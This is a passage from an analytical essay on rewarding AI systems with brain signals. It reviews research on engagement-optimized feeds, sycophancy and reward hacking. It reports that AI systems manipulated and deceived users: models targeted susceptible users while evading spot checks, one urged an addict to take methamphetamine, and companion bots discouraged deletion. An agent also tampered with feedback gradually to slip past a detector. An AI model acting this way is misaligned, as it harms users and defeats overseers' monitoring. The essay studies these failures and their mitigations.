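Larger tests are still at an early stage. A literature search in *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (January 2025) found only five studies, with one to five patients each, and only one was about depression. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (December 2025) describes an ongoing trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors spend several days searching each patient's brain for a useful signal and a place to stimulate, then implant a device and tune it. Patients then switch between kinds of stimulation without knowing which they are getting. One kind responds to the brain signal and another follows a fixed schedule, so the trial can test whether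 responding to the signal adds any benefit.

It needs that comparison because early successes in this field have often faded. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a 2026 review, cites a study of ordinary deep brain stimulation in which more than 80% of depressed patients responded, but they all knew they were receiving it. Two later, larger trials stopped early because active stimulation wasn't significantly better than the control condition. In November 2025, *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* reported on 26 patients with electrodes reaching the nucleus accumbens and a neighboring area. Half of them responded and 35% recovered fully, but these patients also knew the stimulation was on.

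These results are a reason for caution about generalizing from the rat experiments. Doctors have put electrodes in or near the reward circuits of seriously depressed people, and stimulation often failed to make them feel much better, let alone make them addicted. However, doctors choose the sites and settings to avoid euphoria, so the trials provide little evidence about what a machine could do if it were optimizing for it.

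Today's closed-loop devices are limited because they require brain surgery and because, as *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* points out, the signals that mark depression can differ greatly from one person to another. Under the rule above, the current stops when the signal of illness goes away, whereas a system trained to maximize a signal of pleasure would have no such stopping point.

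That safeguard would weaken if the device learned. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain implants, describes controllers that use reinforcement learning to adjust stimulation, mostly for movement disorders. It warns that such a controller could drift away from the behavior its makers tested, and proposes restricting it to approved ranges of voltage, frequency and pulse width.

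A learning controller could also run into Goodhart's law. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, a 2026 meeting report, reports that a slow rhythm near the electrodes in the 26-patient trial was associated with depression and anxiety, and that long-term stimulation reduced it. The rhythm may have weakened because the patients were getting better, or the current may have suppressed it directly. A controller rewarded only for weakening the rhythm would earn the same reward in either case, so its makers would need to keep asking patients how they felt.

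### From current to lessons

During self-stimulation, activity in a reward circuit can rise greatly while the animal goes hungry or the person neglects her family. An AI tutor can use only pictures, sounds and words, which probably affect the circuit less strongly than electrical current does.

Suppose the brain updates its expectation V after each reward by the rule

V ← V + ηδ

where δ is the prediction error and η is the speed of learning. With an ordinary reward r, the error is r − V, so it shrinks as the expectation grows. If r is 5, η is 0.1 and V starts at zero, then after 20 rewards V has reached about 4.4, and the error has fallen from 5 to about 0.6. Now suppose a laser forces the dopamine cells to report an error of 5 every time, whatever the animal expected. After 20 rewards V is 10 and still climbing. Real brains have limits that this calculation leaves out, as the rat that had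 enough of septal current shows. But it captures an important difference, because the pupil gets used to confetti and dopamine cells under a laser can't.

A tutor could partly get around this by keeping its rewards unpredictable, and gambling disorder shows that some people become compulsive without any electrode. Experiments on rats can't tell us whether software can deliberately make people compulsive.

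The variation among subjects is only partly reassuring. Most of Pascoli's mice gave up cocaine once it came with shocks, and most pupils might likewise stop using a tutor that was ruining their evenings. But if the two groups of mice had been taking similar amounts before the shocks, the cutoffs in the table imply that the five that kept going took more cocaine in the last session than the other 16 combined. Similarly, if a company trained one tutor on the total signal from all its pupils, most of that signal would come from those who couldn't stop using the tutor.

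## What has optimizing for engagement and approval shown?

Social media companies rank posts by predicting which ones each user will click on, like, reply to or keep watching, all of which they call engagement. Companies also train chatbots partly on which answers people approve of. Neither kind of system reads brain signals, but billions of people use them, and they are the closest thing yet to a large trial of rewarding software for human reactions. They provide good evidence that such a reward can favor things people don't value, but much weaker evidence that this leaves people worse off.

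### The posts that Twitter's algorithm chose

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 American users install a browser extension in February 2023. For each user, the extension collected the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet.

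The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| How angry the author sounded | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| How angry the tweet made the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's choices also expressed more hostility toward political opponents, and left readers feeling worse about their own opponents.

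Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. But judged by what users said they wanted, the algorithm was only slightly better overall, and it was worse for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's choices made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. They had expected readers to feel happier and calmer, reasoning that a company testing for what brings people back would end up promoting pleasant content. A wristband that measures arousal would probably have given high readings for the algorithm's choices, because readers felt both pleasant and unpleasant emotions more strongly.

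Asking people what they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by the answers in the table's last row, the tweets shown were less angry and less partisan. But this was mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other side, including their attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

The study captured a single moment, and its volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. More recent work on X suggests one reason the algorithm picks posts that people don't want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts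 people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with their own (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the promoted values slightly matched Republicans' own.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies didn't, because people often reply to posts they object to. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If someone keeps arguing with posts they hate, the algorithm may show them more of those posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation in an experiment, and only 149 people supplied individual engagement data. Like the EEG decoders that picked out morally charged words, a count of replies can't distinguish agreement from disagreement.

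### The host who keeps refilling the bowl

A company that cared only about its users' happiness could make the same mistake. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

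Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. The thoughtful side gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it still wants more with probability q. With every post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

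A visit therefore has two phases. The user first reads an average of 1/(1 − q) posts that they want to read. They then read an average of p/(1 − p) more that they don't want, until one fails to hook the impulsive side. The average number of posts per visit, T, and the average net benefit to the user, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The company can observe T but not S. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1.

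| Content | p | q | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.83 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

A visit of about ten posts can be worth a great deal to the user or almost nothing. If p rises above five-sixths in the last case, the net benefit becomes negative and the user's thoughtful side stops visiting. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, and the length of visits would not warn it of the drop. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who quit social media "cold turkey", who are often among its heaviest users.

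Tempting content can be good for people. If posts that are harder to stop reading are also better, so that v equals 2 + p, the net benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.90, where visits are also longest. A company that maximizes the length of visits would therefore increase the benefit to its users at first and then eliminate it. Scores rose and fell in much the same way for the language models that Gao and colleagues optimized against a proxy reward model.

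An AI tutor could lengthen lessons by explaining more clearly, which raises v, or by stopping just short of the answer, which raises p. The time a pupil spends with the tutor would not distinguish between the two.

The model assumes, in the company's favor, that users know how much they benefit on average and stay away if that benefit is negative. The platform can therefore waste the benefit it provides, but it can't leave a typical user worse off than if it didn't exist. This assumption seems wrong for anyone who uses the platform compulsively, and it doesn't fit a ten-year-old whose school has assigned the tutor.

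### What happens when people get a different feed

In the largest experiments so far, giving people a different feed hasn't made them noticeably better off. One might expect it to, if people engage this easily with things that don't benefit them.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. But switching in either direction had no significant effect on life satisfaction or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

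Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternatives to social media platforms' usual rankings, each designed to do some good. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X through a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some kept the usual rankings. Others got rankings that, for example, promoted compassionate posts, added news from reliable sources, or favored political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. On average, the new rankings reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a reduction of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between the parties on a 100-degree warmth scale. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by about 20 seconds a day on Facebook and 10 on Reddit, and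 rose by about 20 on X.

An earlier experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, greatly reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. This also exposed them to less uncivil content, but it didn't measurably change their attitudes.

These results are compatible with the Twitter study, since a tweet can make someone angry for a minute without making them less satisfied with their life two months later. The experiments may also have missed some effects. Stray and colleagues could change what people saw on their computers but not on their phones. In all of these studies, everyone else kept using the usual algorithm, so people still had a reason to write the kind of posts it promotes, and those posts appear in chronological feeds too.

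Still, the simplest explanation is that feed ranking has only a small effect on how people's lives go. Even if social media as a whole is bad for people, the ranking might not be the main reason. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Anyone who uses social media to argue that RLNF would be disastrous has to explain why years of intense optimization have had so little effect on measured wellbeing.

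However, people who moved from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed did shift toward conservative positions on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all such questions. People who moved the other way didn't shift back. A likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing when the algorithm was off. Some of the asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups, since only 24% of users started on the chronological feed, and they had actively chosen it.

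Whether those new opinions are better or worse is a political question, and people can change their minds for good reasons. For RLNF, it matters that software selecting for reactions changed what its users thought and whom they listened to, and that a survey of their wellbeing would not have detected the change. The software's later data then came from people it had already influenced. A tutor using a live brain signal would have the same problem if its pupil had come to crave stickers.

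### The first four seconds of a video

Clicks and replies are crude measures, so a company might hope to do better by measuring the brain. Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, tested whether brain scans help predict what people watch. They used fMRI scans of 36 people watching 32 clips from the YouTube channels of Discovery and Animal Planet. Participants could skip the rest of a clip after the first four seconds. They also rated how positive and how excited each clip made them feel.

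The researchers then tried to predict how well each video had done on YouTube. The table shows how much of the variation between videos each kind of data accounted for, adjusted for the number of measurements used.

| Data from the laboratory | Views per day | Share of the video that viewers watched |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior (choosing videos or continuing to watch) | none | 35% |
| Ratings | about none | none |
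| Brain activity in the first four seconds | 28% | 16% |
| All three | 23% | 51% |

A video tended to get more views if its opening had raised activity in volunteers' nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and lowered it in their anterior insula, which is more active when people are anxious. The volunteers' choices and ratings did not forecast views. Their viewing times forecast how long people watched better than the brain scans did, but adding the scans improved the forecast.

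These percentages are rough because they come from only 32 videos, and YouTube's figures dated from before the scans. According to PsyPost, a later related study found that activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted which projects and videos would be popular online, even among people who differed demographically from the volunteers who were scanned.

This supports Donoso's claim that the brain holds information about what people value that their ratings miss. But a view is a form of engagement. Someone can watch a video without being glad they did, just as someone in Kleinberg's example can take a chip without being glad of it. The brain activity that helped forecast views also came at the start of the video, before the volunteers could have known whether it was worth watching. Activity averaged over the whole video, or taken from its last few seconds, didn't help.

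A neural signal can therefore measure engagement better without measuring welfare better. A program rewarded with this signal would learn to make very engaging openings. To test whether the signal also tracks welfare, researchers would have to ask viewers later whether they were glad to have spent the time, and check whether the scans predicted their answers better than clicks did.

### When a chatbot wants a thumbs-up

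A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies and can adapt them to the person it is talking to. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) warn that this makes a new kind of reward hacking possible. They use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues, such as flattery or affection, to influence what a person wants or believes, gaining short-term rewards at the expense of the person's long-term wellbeing. The reward might be a longer conversation, a personal disclosure or a good rating. The paper's example is Replika companion chatbots that tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Kirk and colleagues suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the AI nor the user intends it, because its effects are then hard to identify.

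In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, played by another language model. Some of these users gave good ratings to manipulative or dishonest replies, and the models reliably learned to produce them. In one conversation, a model urged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week at work.

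The models learned to manipulate even when only 2% of users would reward it. They picked up on cues that a user was susceptible, manipulated that user, and behaved properly with everyone else. Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If a company checked conversations with 50 randomly chosen users, the chance that none were susceptible would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and filtering out bad replies with another model. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

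This is some of the best evidence for the third premise of the argument against RLNF, that training finds actions that raise the signal without producing the good it stands for. But the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward manipulation, so the experiment shows what training does with such users and doesn't measure how many real people are like them. Real people may also be susceptible in ways that leave no obvious clue in the conversation.

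A case with real users followed within months, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said in its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, it said, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

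OpenAI didn't blame the ratings alone, so the episode isn't a clean test of their effect. But it shows how a flawed signal can get past testing. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Donoso's formula for RLNF is similar in that it adds a new reward to an existing one and relies on a weight to balance them.

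The episode also counts against the fourth premise, that people won't notice or correct the problem in time. People noticed within days, and the company reversed the update. Silver and Sutton could fairly cite this as an example of people changing a reward once it starts to cause harm. But the flattery was blatant, and it appeared suddenly in a product that many people were using and discussing with each other. A model that behaved well with 98% of its users, like those in Williams's experiment, would have drawn far fewer complaints.

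### A month with a friendly chatbot

Even without manipulation, people might become attached to a chatbot that does them no good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this on 2,028 UK adults. Each talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The chatbots were five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with seeking a relationship, for example by joking, confiding or claiming to have feelings. They made the versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, called a steering vector, while the model was running. The settings ranged from −1, the coldest and most formal, to +1, the most relationship-seeking, and zero left the model unchanged.

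The trial measured something close to liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because ratings of the colder versions had risen. People rated the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

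The researchers measured wanting by asking how sad people felt when their conversations ended. This averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month. People who had used those versions also expressed more interest in having an AI companion in future. For 23% of all participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The relationship-seeking versions made this more common, with about one additional case for every 23 people who used one of them instead of a colder version.

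The relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People assigned to talk about their emotions ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). But a comparison with a separate group who had only one conversation suggests that this was because the political conversations helped people.

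These effects are small, and sadness at the end of a conversation is a rough measure of craving. The sadness rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it is fairly normal to miss something one has enjoyed. For 45% of participants, liking and wanting rose together. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect from Berridge's work on wanting and liking, and it appeared in ordinary people using a chatbot for a few minutes a day.

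People liked a moderately friendly chatbot best. They found it most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a friendliness level of +0.5. At the full level of +1, they found it less appealing and became less attached, so a program could gain only so much by becoming warmer. A program trained for either engagement or attachment would tend to settle at +0.5, where it would seem pleasantly warm and nobody would have an obvious reason to complain.

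The researchers set the dose themselves, so the trial doesn't show that training on approval would make a model more relationship-seeking. There is some indirect evidence that it might. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of about +0.3. Kirk and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that companies train on preferences from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

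### Money, scale and the option to leave

Social media companies earn money from advertising, which gives them a reason to maximize the time people spend on their platforms, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. This motive surely makes feeds worse, since a company that profits from unwanted scrolling has little reason to look for it. But similar problems can arise without it, so a nonprofit tutor trained with RLNF could have them too. Kleinberg's party host doesn't profit from the chips, and the simulated training that produced manipulation had no advertisers. A well-meaning developer would at least want to know if the training signal was flawed, which is an advantage if there is a way to find out.

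Today's feeds are a harder test than any RLNF system so far because they operate at a larger scale. Platforms run many experiments on very large numbers of people, while a headband tutor might have a few hundred pupils. But a feed can't invent a post that would get a better reaction. A tutor that could write its own material and practice on simulated pupils would have both a large scale and a wide choice of actions. The chatbot experiments are better evidence about such a system than the mild results from feeds.

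Social media users' main protection is that they can delete the app, which also puts pressure on the companies. Fear of losing users was presumably one reason OpenAI acted so quickly. A child can't easily walk out of a lesson, but an adult who chose to wear a headband could take it off, unless the system had made them want to keep it on.

Brain signals could improve on engagement data by distinguishing anger from delight. Twitter's algorithm treated angry and delighted readers as equally engaged, and a decoder that separated them could have helped it show fewer infuriating tweets. Users can already supply some of that information by answering surveys, but they rarely do, whereas a headband would collect it all the time.

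Training on brain signals also gives users less control over what they reveal than training on behavior does. A pupil who wants fewer bursts of confetti can't decide to stop finding them exciting. With behavior, someone who realizes that arguing with a post helps to spread it can stop replying, and someone who doesn't want more cartoons can scroll past one they enjoy.

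## Can brain signals be used without inviting this failure?

People can be flattered and misled into giving good ratings, as the GPT-4o update showed, so a developer who gives up brain signals still has to reward something that a clever system can game. AE Studio defended RLNF by arguing that brain signals carry information that people don't put into words. If that is right, a developer could use a headband to detect some of the flattery that ratings miss, provided that the headband's errors differ from those in the ratings.

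Suppose that a pupil's rating and the headband's reading are each as noisy as the signal in the earlier example, where a lesson's true value accounted for one-fifth of the variance. Averaging the two signals raises that share to one-third if their errors are independent, but only to about 22% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The errors can be correlated when, for example, the pupil enjoys being flattered and this raises both the rating and the reading. The headband then adds little information to the rating.

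### Brain signals when the AI is wrong

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether EEG can supply independent information when an AI misleads people. Seventeen volunteers in virtual-reality headsets watched a landscape from a simulated drone and decided whether each object on the ground was a target. An AI classified each object with a red or blue marker, and the volunteers knew it could be wrong. Half the sessions took place in dim light, which made the objects harder to identify.

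For each volunteer, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from EEG whether that person's decision would be correct. They used brain activity from around the time the marker appeared, hoping to capture what people had seen before the AI's advice swayed them. They then compared ways of combining eight people's answers. The table shows accuracy in dim light.

| Method | When the AI was wrong | All trials |
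|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| EEG only | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| EEG combined with stated confidence | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best member of the team | 82.6% | 91.0% |

When the AI was wrong, a vote among eight people was less accurate than a coin toss, because most of them had followed the same bad advice. On those trials, decisions based only on the team's EEG were much more accurate, and adding people's own answers made them less so. Over all trials, combining EEG with people's answers gave the best results, as expected if the two sources lead to partly different errors.

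Baker and colleagues think that the visual parts of the brain still distinguished targets from other objects about 270 milliseconds after the marker appeared, even when the person went along with the AI. They are inconsistent about this, though, since elsewhere in the paper they credit signs of mental effort at the front of the brain and over the motor cortex.

The test was an offline simulation in which nobody worked in a team. The researchers combined recordings from 17 people into all 24,310 possible groups of eight, so the millions of simulated decisions rest on those 17 people. The final classifiers also appear to have been tested on some of their training trials, which would make the 68.3% figure too high. The researchers trained them on trials with known answers, since each object either was or wasn't a target. A tutor's developers have no such answer key for whether a lesson was good.

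I expect the advantage to shrink if an AI is trained against the same EEG, though nobody has run the experiment. In this study, the AI's errors had not been selected for their effect on the brain, and the advantage depends on that. If an AI were rewarded for a favorable output from the EEG classifier, training would favor displays that changed the early visual response as well as the person's answer, and visual responses are the ones researchers have learned to control best. An AI tutor would have more ways to do this because it controls the whole screen, whereas the AI in this study could have changed only the color and perhaps the timing of a marker.

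That favors training the AI on something else and keeping the EEG as a check. But each time developers discard a version that fails the check, they select for versions that pass it. The check would therefore become less reliable, though more slowly than if the EEG were the reward.

### Recording first and training later

A developer who wants to train on brain signals could record pupils' responses to a fixed set of lessons, turn the recordings into labels, and put the headbands away before training starts. The tutor, like the Tufts robot arm, then can't earn reward by acting on a live person.

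The labels cover only recorded lessons. To score a new lesson, the developer needs a model that predicts the pupil's response, and the tutor can exploit that model's mistakes. Even with an accurate model, training will favor confetti if it delights pupils, just as it would with a live signal. With fixed labels, the tutor gains nothing by changing a pupil's tastes, but it can still be rewarded for delighting a pupil who learns nothing.

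Relying on a person's recorded tastes can also preserve bad ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. If Bob dislikes them when the developers record his tastes, an AI that follows those tastes won't expose him to them. But if he already believes in them by then, the AI will keep him believing in them. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its reward from a client who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

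A developer could record new labels every term. That would keep them up to date, but the tutor's earlier lessons would by then have influenced the pupils who supply them.

### Using the signal only to stop or ask

The tutor could treat an error-related potential as a cue to pause and ask the pupil what went wrong, instead of as a score. KAIST's system is close to this, since it uses brain signals to revise its guess about what a person wants. A false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary question, so even a mediocre decoder might be useful.

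This works only while the tutor has no incentive to avoid interruptions. If its main reward is the number of exercises a pupil completes, every pause reduces its reward, and it gains by making mistakes that the pupil won't notice.

Something similar happened in a simulation. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world where an agent receives its feedback through physical objects. In one version, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can falsify it by pushing or throwing them. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognize this tampering. It caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. They then penalized a new agent whenever the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector put the probability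 above 50%. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being stopped.

Developers could try to make interruptions neither raise nor lower reward, but that is tricky. If they leave interrupted lessons out of the average, a tutor whose lesson is going badly can raise its average reward by provoking an interruption.

Even a headband that detected error signals perfectly would miss the failure that critics of RLNF fear most. A pupil who enjoys the confetti doesn't think anything has gone wrong, so the pupil's brain produces no error signal.

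### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval as a remedy. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and is trained only on the supervisor's answer. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, this raises the score of whichever action it happened to ask about.

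Suppose a tutor chooses equally often between explaining, which deserves a score of 1, and throwing confetti, which deserves 0. Confetti also lifts the pupil's mood, which adds 5 to any reading taken at the time. In ordinary training, explaining scores 1 and confetti scores 0 + 5 = 5, so training favors throwing confetti. With decoupled approval, half of the questions about each action come while confetti is falling, so each action gets an average bonus of 2.5. Explaining then scores 3.5 and confetti 2.5, which preserves both their order and the 1-point gap between them.

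Uesato and colleagues prove that this works in general if the corruption adds the same amount whatever the question. For one common training method, the average update is

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

where k is the action the agent asks about, δ is the honest feedback on it, c is the corruption, and ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. The corruption splits off into its own term because the agent chose the two actions independently. The average of ∇log π(k) is always zero, so that term disappears.

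They tested the method in a task where agents collect apples. The table shows the versions trained with this method and two agents for comparison.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

With a second training method, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself rather than from decoupling. A supervisor giving approval judges each action by its long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead and has no reason to set up chances to tamper later. In the experiment, this supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards.

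A brain signal is a poor substitute for that supervisor. A burst of delight is a reaction to the moment, so it doesn't reflect the effect on next month's lessons. The pupil would also have to react to an action the tutor has only described. A headband might then record how much the pupil looks forward to confetti, which is closer to wanting than to approval.

The proof also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about themselves. The effect of a general good mood cancels out, but if confetti makes the pupil want more confetti, questions about confetti get more favorable answers while questions about explaining don't. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method could still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave this to future work.

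### Staying close to a trusted teacher

RLHF already limits how far training can move a model from its starting point. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask what kind of limit would prevent reward hacking. They start with a trusted base policy, such as the habits of an ordinary good teacher, and assume that the measured reward has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations that policy produces. They define reward hacking as training on the measured reward that leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy.

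They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the trained agent distributes its time over situations and actions. If the right-hand side is above zero, the agent must be better than the teacher it started from. The proof assumes that the agent never enters a situation the base policy never enters.

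The guarantee is hard to obtain with a noisy signal. The measured gain can never exceed √χ², the limit set by the agent's drift, so the right-hand side is positive only if the agent achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that limit. This threshold is about 44% for a correlation of 0.9 and about 89% for 0.45, the correlation in the earlier headband example.

This limit differs from the usual one in two ways. First, χ² penalizes rare, extreme changes much more heavily than KL divergence. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, changing 1% of lessons gave a KL divergence of about 0.15, but χ² would be about 100,000. Second, it covers the situations an agent reaches as well as the choices it makes in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent rewarded for saving money gave slightly less insulin each time. Each choice was similar to the base policy's, but together they took patients far outside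 the healthy range. A tutor could likewise lengthen the suspense a little each day until its pupil struggled to stop using the headband.

The table shows the median true reward in five tests, where higher is better. The rewards for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | Usual limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
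| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a limit, every agent did worse than the policy it started from. In the traffic task, which rewarded average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that the highway stayed clear. The new limit beat the usual one in every task, but only slightly for the language model. (For single chatbot replies, limiting situations comes to the same thing as limiting actions, so χ² was the only change there.)

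These figures use the best strength for each limit, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. A tutor's developers couldn't do that. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point this out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and instead train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation. This improved the agent's worst-case results, but somebody has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. They also found that Laidlaw's agents still visited some situations the base policy hadn't, because the network that estimates drift hadn't trained for long enough.

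In a language-model test, Liu and colleagues found that using several reward models together brought only a limited improvement over the base policy. Adding more decoders to a headband may therefore not be enough to make it safe, especially if the decoders all learn from the same recordings.

Drift limits look like the most practical protection for a first RLNF system, but a tutor held close to ordinary teaching can't discover a much better way to teach. The limits also depend on what the developers record, so they can't account for a pupil's growing craving if the software's description of the situation leaves it out.

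### Penalizing changes in what people want

Another approach is to measure that craving and penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how a new recommendation system would change their tastes. They then reward the new system for content that would appeal to three versions of the user:

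- the user as they are now, after the system has influenced them
- the user as they were at the start
- the user as they would have become if they had seen random recommendations

The third version roughly approximates how tastes would change without a system steering them. A system that turns everyone into a fan of one easily satisfied genre does well under the first version and badly under the other two.

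In tests on simulated users, a system trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current tastes, −0.08 by their original tastes and −1.09 by the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The penalized system scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same measures. Its engagement was about 30% lower, but users would have liked its content under all three sets of tastes. The results were similar when the system trained on a model learned from past behavior instead of the true rules for how the simulated users changed.

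A system that didn't plan for the long term also shifted people's tastes, though less, so preventing a tutor from planning ahead would not be enough.

Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real people change in more complicated ways. Their method also relies on an assumption about how people's choices reveal their tastes. For a tutor, though, the main difficulty is that education is supposed to change what people want. If a pupil is bored by fractions in September and enjoys them by June, the penalty would count much of that change against the tutor. The developer could exempt a growing interest in fractions, but would again have to decide in advance which changes are good.

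### Paying only up to a limit

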